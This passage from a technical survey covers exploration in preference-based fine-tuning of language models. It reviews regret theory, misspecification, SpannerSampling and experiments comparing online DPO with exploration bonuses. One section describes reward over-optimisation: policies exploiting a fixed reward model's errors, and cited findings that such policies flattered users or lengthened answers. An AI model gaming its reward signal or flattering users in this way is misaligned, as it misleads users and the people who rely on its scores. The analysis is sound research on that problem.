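The gradient at $w_0$ is a fixed feature vector with one entry per weight. In the two-weight network the approximation is $(w_1+w_2-1)x$. At weights $(1.1,1.1)$ and $x=1$ it gives 1.20 instead of 1.21, but at $(3,2)$ it gives 4 instead of 6. A very wide network can fit its data with tiny changes to each weight, so the approximation stays accurate.

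Zhou, Li and Gu used this approximation in 2020 for NeuralUCB, a bandit algorithm that computes its exploration bonus from the gradients. Verma and colleagues extended it to comparisons in 2024 under the name neural dueling bandits. Their learner uses the strongest-challenger rule, and its regret is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T/\kappa$ up to logarithmic factors, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ counts the directions in which the gradients vary appreciably.

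The theorem requires a network width that grows polynomially with $T$, and $\tilde d$ can also grow with $T$. Kassraie and Krause proved in 2022 that a related method always learns, but their bound on the average loss shrinks only as $T^{-1/(2n)}$ for inputs with $n$ coordinates. With 10 coordinates, halving that bound takes about a million times as much feedback.

It is uncertain how closely language models match the linear theory. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, cite some evidence that fine-tuning of deep models stays near the linear regime. If it does, the theory describes training fairly well, but the model cannot learn new features.

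That restriction can greatly increase the number of features needed. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) proves that the number of random fixed features needed to approximate a single neuron grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The result doesn't apply directly to pretrained features, which aren't random, but it shows how much a network can gain from adjusting its features.

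### When no reward in the class is correct

Every regret proof so far needs a confidence set that contains the true reward. If the features of a response don't record whether its arithmetic is right, no weight vector $\theta$ can assign a higher reward for correct arithmetic, and the set contains only wrong rewards. Theorists measure this misspecification by $\zeta$, the largest error of the best reward function in the class.

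In a linear bandit, small errors can add up. Suppose each past reward differs from a linear function by at most $\zeta$. The errors can then shift the least-squares estimate for a feature vector $z$ by up to

$$\zeta\sum_{i=1}^n|z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_i| \;\le\; \zeta\sqrt n\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

If the data cover all directions evenly, $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the shift can reach $\zeta\sqrt d$ however much data there is. Lattimore and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learner can always find an option within about $\zeta\sqrt d$ of the best by trying only a few options. Du and colleagues had shown that getting within order $\zeta$ of the best can require trying essentially every option. With 4,096 features and $\zeta = 0.01$, $\zeta\sqrt d$ is 0.64, most of the range for rewards between 0 and 1.

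For general reward classes without a KL penalty, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) likewise finds that a worst-case reward error of $\sqrt B$ adds $\sqrt B$ to the regret bound at every step.

A KL penalty makes small errors less costly. Suppose two responses have identical features but true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and the reference model produces each half of the time. Every reward function in the class rates them equally, so $\zeta$ is 0.01 and the learner never changes the proportions. Its permanent loss is

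$$\beta\log\cosh(\zeta/\beta) \approx \frac{\zeta^2}{2\beta} \quad\text{for }\zeta\ll\beta,$$

or 0.0024 at $\beta=0.02$. Without the penalty, choosing between the two at random would lose 0.01. If the rewards were 0.6 and 0.4, the penalised loss would be 0.086, close to the unpenalised 0.1.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, adapt KL-UCB to this setting. Their algorithm fits the reward by least squares and adds $\zeta$ to the exploration bonus of every response, so that the optimistic reward still lies above the true one. For $N$ reward functions, they state a regret bound of order

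$$\frac1\beta\Big[d_{\mathcal R}\log\frac{NT}\delta + T\zeta^2\Big],$$

where $d_{\mathcal R}$ is again the eluder dimension based on squared uncertainties. The first term is the usual regret of KL-UCB. The second grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss need not fall below order $\zeta^2/\beta$, however many labels the learner collects.

The second term seems to lack a factor of $d_{\mathcal R}$. The bonus covers the estimation error only if its radius is at least $\sqrt\lambda$. In the theorem, $\lambda$ is at least $T\zeta^2$, but the radius grows only like the square root of a logarithm. Increasing the radius to match makes the term $d_{\mathcal R}T\zeta^2/\beta$, which agrees with the $\sqrt d$ in the linear case. With $\zeta=0.001$ and $\beta=0.02$, the corrected average loss is about 0.0005 for 10 features and 0.2 for 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms.

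The result also requires the learner to know $\zeta$, although Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several candidate values and choosing among them. It assumes that the feedback consists of rewards rather than comparisons. And because $\zeta$ is a maximum over all prompts and responses, a large error on one string out of $10^{470}$ makes $\zeta$ large, even if no sensible policy would produce that string. A bound based on the errors that the learner's policies encounter would suit language models better, and Hong and colleagues list this as future work.

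### Exponential eluder dimension in simple networks

Even a correct reward class can have too many uncertain directions. For linear rewards the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the length of the weight vector. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that for a single ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs it is at least

$$\Big(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

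With $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.025$ and 10 inputs, the lower bound is 100,000, while the linear formula gives about 37. Dong and colleagues independently proved an exponential lower bound in the same year.

The proof is short. Take a large set of unit vectors in which no two have an inner product above $1-\varepsilon$. In $d$ dimensions there is room for at least $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ of them. For each vector $u$ in the set, the function

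$$f_u(x) = \max\{\langle u,x\rangle-(1-\varepsilon),\,0\}$$

equals $\varepsilon$ at $u$ and zero at all the others. A learner that has tested every vector except $u$ and always seen zero still can't tell whether the reward at $u$ is zero or $\varepsilon$.

A tighter proof wouldn't remove this failure, because if one such function is the true reward and only these vectors are available, any algorithm has to search for the single vector with a positive reward. An optimistic algorithm would try them one by one. The complexity measure defined in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) never exceeds the eluder dimension, but it is also exponential for ReLU functions of this kind.

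But the construction needs a reward that is flat almost everywhere and provides no information about where the good response lies. Rewards for text may be less flat, because a partly improved answer often wins more comparisons. Nonlinearity alone doesn't cause the problem. Li and colleagues show that the class of parity functions, which multiply some subset of $d$ inputs equal to $\pm1$, has eluder dimension at most $d$. Writing the same class as a linear function followed by any increasing function would take about $2^{d/2}$ features.

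With a KL penalty, one guarantee survives without the eluder dimension, the logarithmic regret of greedy sampling, at the price of its factor $e^{2/\beta}$.

### Searching through all possible responses

The dueling algorithms maximise an optimistic score over every response, which is impossible for text. But sampling from a language model takes little compute, so Foster and colleagues ask what a learner can do if it can only draw responses and see their features. They study linear softmax policies, the Gibbs policies for linear rewards, and count labels and samples separately. A weak oracle lets the learner sample only from the reference model, while a strong oracle lets it sample from the policy for any weight vector.

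They measure coverage by the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises a response's probability,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The number of labels needn't depend on $C_{\text{cov}}$. XPO, for example, needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels even if the reference model almost never gives a good answer. Computation does depend on it. For rewards of size at most 1, Foster and colleagues construct problems on which any algorithm needs either a number of labels proportional to the number of possible responses, or at least order

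$$\min\big(e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_{\text{cov}}\big)$$

samples, even with the strong oracle.

Each problem has one good response, which the reference model rarely produces. The learner can sample from the reference model until that response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts. It can instead try other weight vectors, but a policy produces the response often only if its weights point close to $\theta^*$. An unguided search for that direction takes time exponential in $d$.

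The formula is weaker than it looks at the scale of current models. With 4,096 features and $\beta=0.02$, the first term is about 2.3. The minimum for that many features is at most about 3,000, at $\beta=0.0625$. The theorem shows that coverage can limit computation in principle, but not that a model with 4,096 features needs billions of samples.

#### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that matches the lower bound up to polynomial factors. It needs only samples from the reference model and works in two phases.

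1. In the spanner phase, it draws many pairs of responses to each prompt and computes the uncertainty of each pair. It discards a pair below a threshold $\nu$. When it finds one above the threshold, it requests the rewards of both responses, updates $\Sigma$ and moves on to the next prompt.
2. In the exploration phase, it repeatedly fits $\theta$ to all the data, draws a baseline response $y'$ from the reference model, and draws a second response from a truncated Gibbs policy. This policy uses the estimated reward difference from $y'$ if the pair's uncertainty is at most $\nu$, and a difference of zero otherwise. The rewards of both responses join the data.

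In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, about one pair in 50 contains C. Once the algorithm has tested A against B, it discards further pairs of A and B unlabeled, and requests a label as soon as C appears. The elliptical potential lemma limits how many pairs can exceed the threshold, so drawing more samples in the first phase improves coverage without a proportional increase in labels.

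The algorithm explores by seeking uncertainty, without an optimistic bonus, and truncation keeps the second phase from optimising badly estimated rewards. To draw from the truncated policy, the algorithm samples candidates from the reference model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Without truncation, an error in $\theta$ could make the policy favour responses so rare under the reference model that sampling would take far more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts.

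For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, SpannerSampling needs about

$$T_{\text{data}} = \frac{R_{\max}^2d^2}{\beta\min(\varepsilon,\beta)} \text{ labels}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C_{\text{cov}}R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,T_{\text{data}}^2 \text{ samples}$$

up to logarithms. With 10 features, $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C_{\text{cov}}=1{,}000$, that is 10,000 labels and $10^{13}$ sampled responses. The final policy is expensive too, because each answer it gives takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws from the reference model. If the optimal policy had a KL divergence of 25 from the reference model, $C_{\text{cov}}$ would be at least 70 billion.

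#### Limits of a modified training objective

VPO and XPO put exploration into the training loss and then sample from the trained policy. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can be efficient in both labels and running time on every linear softmax problem, even if its running time may grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. It encodes a logical formula in the features, so that a policy produces informative responses only if its weights solve a hard logic problem. The theorem doesn't apply to SpannerSampling, which filters and rejects samples, so its responses don't come directly from a linear softmax policy. Because the theorem is about the worst case, gradient training of XPO may still work well on ordinary text.

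Generating text token by token creates a further mismatch. A language model with all but its last layer frozen is a linear softmax policy over the next token, whereas the Gibbs policy for a linear reward is a linear softmax policy over complete responses. Foster and colleagues show that the token-level model generally can't represent this Gibbs policy. If the optimal policy does have the token-level form, another of their algorithms needs coverage only at each token, which can be a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole responses. For example, if the optimal policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the probability of the whole response increases by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

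All of these algorithms keep the features fixed. Foster and colleagues describe the extension to nonlinear policies as perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

### Preferences without a single reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who tends to prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ must also tend to prefer $a$ to $c$, but real preferences can form cycles. If people prefer a brief answer to a friendly one, a friendly answer to a thorough one, and a thorough answer to a brief one, each 60% of the time, no reward function can reproduce their choices.

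The fitted reward then depends on which pairs the learner compares. If it compares all three pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three answers equal rewards. If it almost never compares the thorough answer with the brief one, the fitted reward implies that the brief answer would beat the thorough one 69% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. An optimistic learner chooses which pairs to compare, so its exploration strategy affects the reward it fits.

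With balanced comparisons the fit keeps a clear meaning. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that response $i$ beats response $j$. When every pair appears equally often, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\sum_j\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)=\sum_jp_{ij}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The left side increases with $\hat r_i$, so the estimate ranks responses by their average chance of winning, called the Borda score. This score exists for any set of preferences, but the response with the highest score can lose to another response more often than it wins. Suppose response 1 beats both others 51% of the time and response 2 beats response 3 99% of the time. Response 2 has the highest Borda score, but response 1 beats it 51% of the time.

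*Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) shows that learning the Borda winner is slower than learning the best response under Bradley–Terry. Its features describe pairs of items, and its regret sums the shortfalls of both items in each comparison. Every algorithm has regret of at least order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, and an algorithm that explores first and then commits to one item nearly matches this bound. At this rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times at a $\sqrt T$ rate.

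In the example that proves the lower bound, all good items tie when compared with one another, so the learner has to keep showing people comparisons with bad items to find out which good item has the highest score. Under Bradley–Terry, however, a learner can gather its information while showing mostly good responses.

A bilinear preference model keeps linear features but allows cycles. Lee and colleagues use

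$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\big),$$

where $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$, so swapping the two responses swaps the probabilities. If the three answers have features at angles of 120° in a plane, a suitable 2 × 2 matrix reproduces the 60% cycle exactly. The model also includes linear Bradley–Terry rewards: adding a constant feature of 1 to every response lets $\Theta$ express the difference $\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\rangle$.

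When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the target becomes a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. In the example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. In the penalised version, each side's objective also includes a penalty of weight $\beta$ on its policy. Lee's group prove that a policy's shortfall from this equilibrium is at most proportional to the squared error in $\Theta$, as with KL-penalised rewards. They also analyse a learner that explores first and then commits, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{rT/\beta}/C_{\min}^2$. Here $2r$ bounds the rank of $\Theta$, and $C_{\min}$ again measures how well the available responses cover the feature directions. This bound has no explicit factor of $d$, but it grows much faster with $T$ than their logarithmic bound for greedy sampling.

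#### Imperfect annotators

Even if an ideal reward exists, the people and models that provide labels may deviate from it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* assumes $M$ sources that each label every comparison. Over $T$ rounds, each source's choice probabilities may differ from an ideal judge's by at most $\omega$ in total. An algorithm that weights comparisons to limit the effect of these deviations has regret of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, ignoring other factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Pooling the labels as if they were all correct can raise regret to order $\min\{\omega\sqrt T, T\}$.

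With 10,000 rounds, five sources and $\omega=100$, the two terms for the careful algorithm are 45 and 100. More sources would reduce only the first term. Naive pooling can lose on the order of 10,000.

A consistent annotator bias weakens even the careful guarantee. If every annotator favours longer answers by 5 percentage points, $\omega$ is $0.05\,T$ and the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$, even with more annotators who share that preference.

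Treating disagreement as error can also hide real differences between people. If half of the annotators prefer response A 98% of the time and the other half prefer response B just as often, the pooled labels split evenly. A single reward model would rate the two responses as equal, although every annotator strongly prefers one of them.

### Optimism against a fallible reward model

Optimism works because a new judgement can correct an overestimate. In practice, the labels often come from a reward model that developers trained once on human comparisons and then left unchanged. The theorems still apply, but the true reward in them is that model's score, so an algorithm with low regret finds responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not people like them.

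Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, the reward model scores C highly by mistake, and people would rate C below both A and B. A greedy learner would almost never produce C, so its failure to explore would protect users from the error. An optimistic learner would try C within a few rounds, receive a high score, and then answer C almost every time.

Optimism tends to find such errors because it favours unfamiliar responses, on which the reward model has often had little training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how uncertainty enters the KL-penalised objective. If a learner's belief about a response's reward is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the optimistic and pessimistic rewards are

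$$\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]=\mu+\frac{s^2}{2\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

The optimistic formula averages the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ that a response would receive in the Gibbs policy. In the pessimistic formula, an adversary chooses the reward distribution and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the learner's belief.

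| Response | $\mu$ | $s$ | Optimistic reward at $\beta=0.1$ | Pessimistic reward at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

When people provide the labels, an optimistic learner tries an unfamiliar response and soon gets an accurate estimate of its quality. But if a fixed reward model scores the response at 0.8 where people would give it 0.3, every further query returns a score near 0.8. The learner becomes more certain of the wrong value, and its exploration bonus disappears, leaving no sign of the error.

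Even a learner with no uncertainty about the scores exploits the reward model's errors. Suppose the errors across the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3 and independent of true quality. At $\beta=0.1$, the Gibbs policy for the scores favours overrated responses, which makes its average error $0.3^2/0.1=0.9$ higher than the reference model's. The errors alone therefore raise its average score by 0.9 without improving quality, and the shift towards overrated responses adds 0.45 to the KL penalty. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

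Hahami and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a stronger reward model stood in for human judgement. As training continued, its scores diverged from those of the reward model used for training. Hahami and colleagues also cite studies which found that policies trained this way flattered users or wrote longer answers. The KL penalty limits the damage when the reward model's errors are normally distributed, but Hong and colleagues note that it can fail when a few errors are extremely large. A policy can then greatly raise its score by giving slightly more probability to a few responses, with almost no increase in the KL penalty.

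A learner can be optimistic about what the reward model would score and pessimistic about whether people would agree. Querying the reward model resolves only the first uncertainty. To handle the second, the pessimistic formula needs a reliable $s$, and agreement among several reward models doesn't prove that a score is right, because they can share the same error. New human comparisons of the policy's latest responses address the problem more directly, because they test the responses the policy has learned to favour.

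Even with fresh human labels, the modelled reward differs from what people would want on reflection. In the theorems, $r^*$ is whatever function reproduces the choices judges make at the time. If hurried raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time, the wrong answer's true reward is 0.85 higher, and a learner with zero regret favours it. The analysis of imperfect sources defines regret against an ideal judge, but it must assume a limit on how far the raters deviate from that judge. Comparisons from the same raters can't verify this limit, and collecting more of them would only increase the learner's confidence that the wrong answer is better.

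## Experiments with exploration in language models

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. They extrapolate that it would be a thousand times more data-efficient at a million comparisons. The method selects comparisons about which its reward network is uncertain, and it doesn't use an optimistic bonus.

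### The Gemma experiment

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human judgements, simulated all the human feedback in the experiment. It scored both responses and picked the winner at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability. The same simulator then compared the trained models with the Gemma model before RLHF on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than Gemma and so makes sufficiently complex choices. However, a policy could also win this comparison by exploiting the simulator's errors.

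They compared four learners, which worked through up to 200,000 prompts in batches of 64.

- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the initial model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects new responses from its latest policy every 400 batches (25,600 comparisons), then retrains from the initial model on all the data so far.
- Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every batch.
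- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a different rule for choosing which two responses to compare.

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best.

### A network that represents its own uncertainty

The exploration rule needs an uncertainty estimate for a network whose features change during training. One approach is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Xiong and colleagues describe 2023 work by Coste and colleagues, who trained five reward models and subtracted the variance of their scores from the average. This pessimistic use of uncertainty reduced reward over-optimisation.

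Asghari's group uses an epistemic neural network because training 100 separate copies of a 9-billion-parameter model would take far too much compute. The network takes an extra input, an index from 0 to 100, and can give a different reward for each index. The versions for different indices share one large network and differ only in small output networks, called heads. Index 0 gives the ordinary estimate. Every other index adds the outputs of two heads, one with fixed random weights and one that training adjusts to fit the comparisons.

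The fixed heads make the versions disagree about responses unlike those in the data. Where there are many comparisons, each trained head learns to cancel the fixed random head paired with it. In the linear example with 100 comparisons of $a$ with $c$ and four of $b$ with $c$, a version that starts with random weights $p$ ends up differing from the ordinary estimate by $\Sigma^{-1}p$ if the fit uses squared error and a weight penalty of 1. It keeps 1/101 of its random weight for $a$ and 1/5 for $b$, so the versions nearly agree about $a$ but still disagree about $b$.

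In this example, the versions disagree about 20 times as much about $b$ as about $a$, while the uncertainty $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ is only 4.5 times as large for $b$. All the versions fit the same labels, so their disagreement doesn't reflect the noise in those labels and can understate the uncertainty about a well-tested response. The versions also share the large network's features, so they can all miss the same property of a response.

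### Choosing the most informative pair

For each prompt, the learner draws 16 responses from its current policy, which gives 120 possible pairs. For each pair, it computes the probability that one response beats the other under each of the 100 versions of the reward. It then requests a judgement on the pair for which this probability varies most.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Judges might well split evenly on the first pair, but the learner would gain little from the outcome because all the versions predict an even split.

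Measuring variance in probability also avoids one-sided comparisons. If half the versions put a reward difference at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the probability of winning has a standard deviation of 0.12. If they split between 4.5 and 5.5, the standard deviation is 0.003, although they disagree about the reward difference just as much.

This learner uses uncertainty only to choose which pair the judge sees. It trains the policy on the estimated reward itself, whereas a UCB learner would add uncertainty to that estimate. The selection rule is closer to MaxInP, which also picks the most uncertain pair, but MaxInP picks from a set of plausible winners and this rule picks from 16 samples from the policy.

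The learner can therefore compare only what its policy already produces. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that gives C a probability of 1% produces it in about 15% of such sets of 16 responses. Once that probability falls to one in a million, C appears in about 16 sets per million. Each token in a candidate response must also be among the five most probable at that step, so a response that needs any other token never appears.

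### What the tenfold gain includes

Online learners have a separate problem, which is that their performance collapses after some number of batches. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limits the damage but gives a worse final policy. Asghari's group instead add a small positive number $\epsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal. When the reward model compares $Y$ with $Y'$, the signal for making $Y$ more likely is

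$$p(Y\succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

If the reward model gives $Y$ a 60% chance of winning, the two responses receive signals of 0.10 and −0.10 without the nudge. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a value chosen here for illustration, they receive 0.12 and −0.08. In their ablation, the nudge prevented the collapse even when the learning rate was not lowered.

The paper doesn't explain why this works. In ordinary policy-gradient training, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. But these responses use only the five most probable tokens, so adding a constant steadily moves probability towards those tokens and away from the rest. That may keep the policy from drifting into incoherent text. This effect is nearly the opposite of that of the bonuses in VPO and XPO, which make typical responses less likely.

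A second ablation removed the reward model and trained the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does. The best version performed somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF with a reward model.

The tenfold gain over offline RLHF comes from several changes, including fresh comparisons and a different way of training the policy. The offline learner trains its policy on random pairs of responses without the nudge. The online learners also train on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among 16.

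The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration isolates the choice of pairs much better. Online RLHF picks two of 16 responses at random for judgement, while information-directed exploration picks the most uncertain pair. Information-directed exploration also replaces a linear reward head with a small network, but that change did not help the other learners. Its advantage is therefore evidence that choosing pairs by uncertainty helps, but the factor of ten doesn't measure how much.

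Existing regret theorems do not cover this system. Its features change during training, and its KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of the policy's recent weights instead of a fixed reference model. The paper mentions neither repeated training runs nor a control for response length, and details needed to reproduce the results were deliberately left out.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

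To project further gains, Asghari's group fitted each learner's win rate after $n$ comparisons with the curve

$$w(n) = 1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b}.$$

They then calculated that offline RLHF would need about a billion comparisons to match the win rate of information-directed exploration at a million comparisons. That is 5,000 times as many as the offline learner used. The gain at 200,000 comparisons also has to be extrapolated, because the exploring learner passed the best measured offline result before it reached 20,000 comparisons.

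The projection is sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, the exploring learner's $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline learner's. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The projection also depends on both learners' win rates continuing to rise towards 100%. If offline RLHF levels off below that, no number of comparisons would be enough for it to match the exploring learner. The projected gain disappears if the exploring learner levels off.

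### Earlier experiments

Before researchers had practical uncertainty estimates for language models, they used simple ways to make the two responses differ. Xiong and colleagues describe three of these as substitutes for the enhancer in their theory, although none measures uncertainty. Anthropic compared responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The third, best-of-$n$, keeps the highest-scoring of several responses.

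Their own main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, Open-LLaMA-3B, with $\beta = 0.1$. A 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13B, replaced human judges and also scored the results. Offline DPO was trained on 77,000 comparisons. The online version started with 25,000 of these and collected another 52,000 over three rounds.

| Method | New judgements during training | Average reward | Average response length |
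|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 241 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | None | 2.59 | 240 |
| Iterative DPO | 52,000 | 2.67 | 263 |

Multi-step rejection sampling fits its own reward model to the offline data and uses it to label new responses. It achieved most of the improvement over offline DPO without any new judgements from UltraRM-13B. The iterative learner drew its second response from the initial model, so this experiment tested the effect of fresh data, not that of an enhancer. GPT-4 preferred the iterative learner's responses to those of offline DPO on 42 of 100 prompts, preferred offline DPO's on 13, and judged the rest ties.

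A larger test did use best-of-8 as the enhancer, with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. After three rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.5%, or 24.2% when adjusted for length. The baselines were offline DPO and fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ responses. They didn't include online DPO without the enhancer, so the results can't show how much the enhancer contributed.

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Asghari's, found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty significantly improved reward models. They kept the language model fixed. According to Asghari's group, earlier work on active exploration achieved savings by factors of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

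### Bonuses compared with online DPO

Studies of optimistic training objectives allow a cleaner comparison, because the baseline, online DPO, also receives new preference data in every round. The results below use KL penalties. Each learner trained for three rounds on labels from a reward or ranking model.

| Tested by | Model | Source of labels | Measure | Online DPO | With a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
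| Bai and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 22.2% | SELM 24.3%, COPO 26.9% |
| Bai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 33.2% | SELM 34.7%, COPO 35.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 8-billion-parameter reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 36.1% | XPO 38.2%, SE-POPO 40.1% |
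| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | The same | Win rate, judged by the training reward model | 72.4% | XPO 73.0%, SE-POPO 73.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Another 8-billion-parameter reward model | Win rate over the initial model | 73.1% | SELM 74.2%, XPO 72.4%, VPO 71.6%, GEB 74.3–75.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | The same | Win rate over the initial model | 78.4% | SELM 77.6%, XPO 79.7%, VPO 78.6%, GEB 79.7–81.0% |

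Scores are comparable only within a row, because the models, labels and prompts differ between rows. In each row, the newest method's developers ran the comparison, and their method came first or tied for first.

The gains are small compared with the likely noise. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 36% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points from the choice of prompts alone, if each prompt counts as a win or loss. These tables give one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SELM, XPO and VPO each beat online DPO on one of the two models and lost to it on the other. Only their own method, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), beat online DPO on both, by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

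Some of the gains may come partly from tuning. COPO's 35.5% on Llama is the best result from three bonus weights, all scored on the same benchmark. The other two reached 33.8% and 34.8%.

### Whether the gain comes from exploration

An exploration bonus is supposed to help by changing which responses the learner collects. The first round's responses come from the initial model whatever the training objective, so a lead over online DPO after that round can't come from better data. If exploration works as intended, the lead should grow in later rounds.

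| Method | Model | Lead after round 1 | Lead after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 5.9 points | 4.7 points |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| SE-POPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first four rows use length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores from Bai and colleagues, and the last two use win rates from Chen and colleagues, with the training reward model as judge. COPO had its entire lead after the first round, so the lead must come from the bonus's direct effect on training or some other difference between the runs, not from the responses that exploration collected. SELM, XPO and SE-POPO show the pattern expected if exploration helps, though the differences are small. For SE-POPO, the pattern depends on the prompts, as its lead shrank from 1.9 to 1.1 points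 on those from AlpacaEval with the same reward model as judge.

Direct evidence of greater variety is weak too. Li and colleagues find that GEB samples more responses that have a low probability under the reference model. But the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output was 27.0% for online DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% for the three versions of GEB.

Bonuses can also make responses longer. XPO and SE-POPO lower the log-probability of the opponent's responses, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages longer output. Their models' responses were about 4% longer than those of online DPO. The AlpacaEval scores adjust for length, but the win rates from the training reward model don't. On Llama, COPO ranks above SELM only with the adjustment. Without it, COPO scores 32.9% and SELM 34.8%.

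### The choice of opponent

In one ablation, the source of the second response affected reward more than the bonus did in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues trained online DPO either with both responses from the latest policy or with one from the latest policy and one from the initial model. From the second round to the third, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 when both responses came from the latest policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the initial model. (The printed table swaps the two third-round values, as the paper's main results and discussion make clear.) In the main experiment, SE-POPO's average reward on the same benchmark was 0.63 higher than online DPO's.

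This agrees with the theory of one-sided preferences. By the second round, the policy already beat the initial model about 87% of the time, so further comparisons with that model had fairly predictable outcomes. The two versions differ more clearly in average reward than in win rate, where they ended at 91.2% and 89.4%.

### Three rounds instead of thousands

The theorems for VPO, XPO and SE-POPO describe a learner that updates after every comparison, but these experiments updated the policy only three times, so exploration could influence only the second and third batches of data. Xiong's theorem allows large batches, but it requires 36 of them even with only 10 features. The experiments also trained entire networks by gradient descent, which none of these theorems covers. The Gemma learner made more than 3,000 updates over 200,000 comparisons, which gave it many more chances to use what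 it had learned, but it has no theorem.

COPO's implementation departs from its theory in two further ways. In each round, Bai and colleagues generate one new response per prompt and rank it with the two responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They keep the best and the worst, so the training pair may not include the new response. They also replace the reference model with the latest policy after every round, whereas the regret theorem assumes it is fixed.

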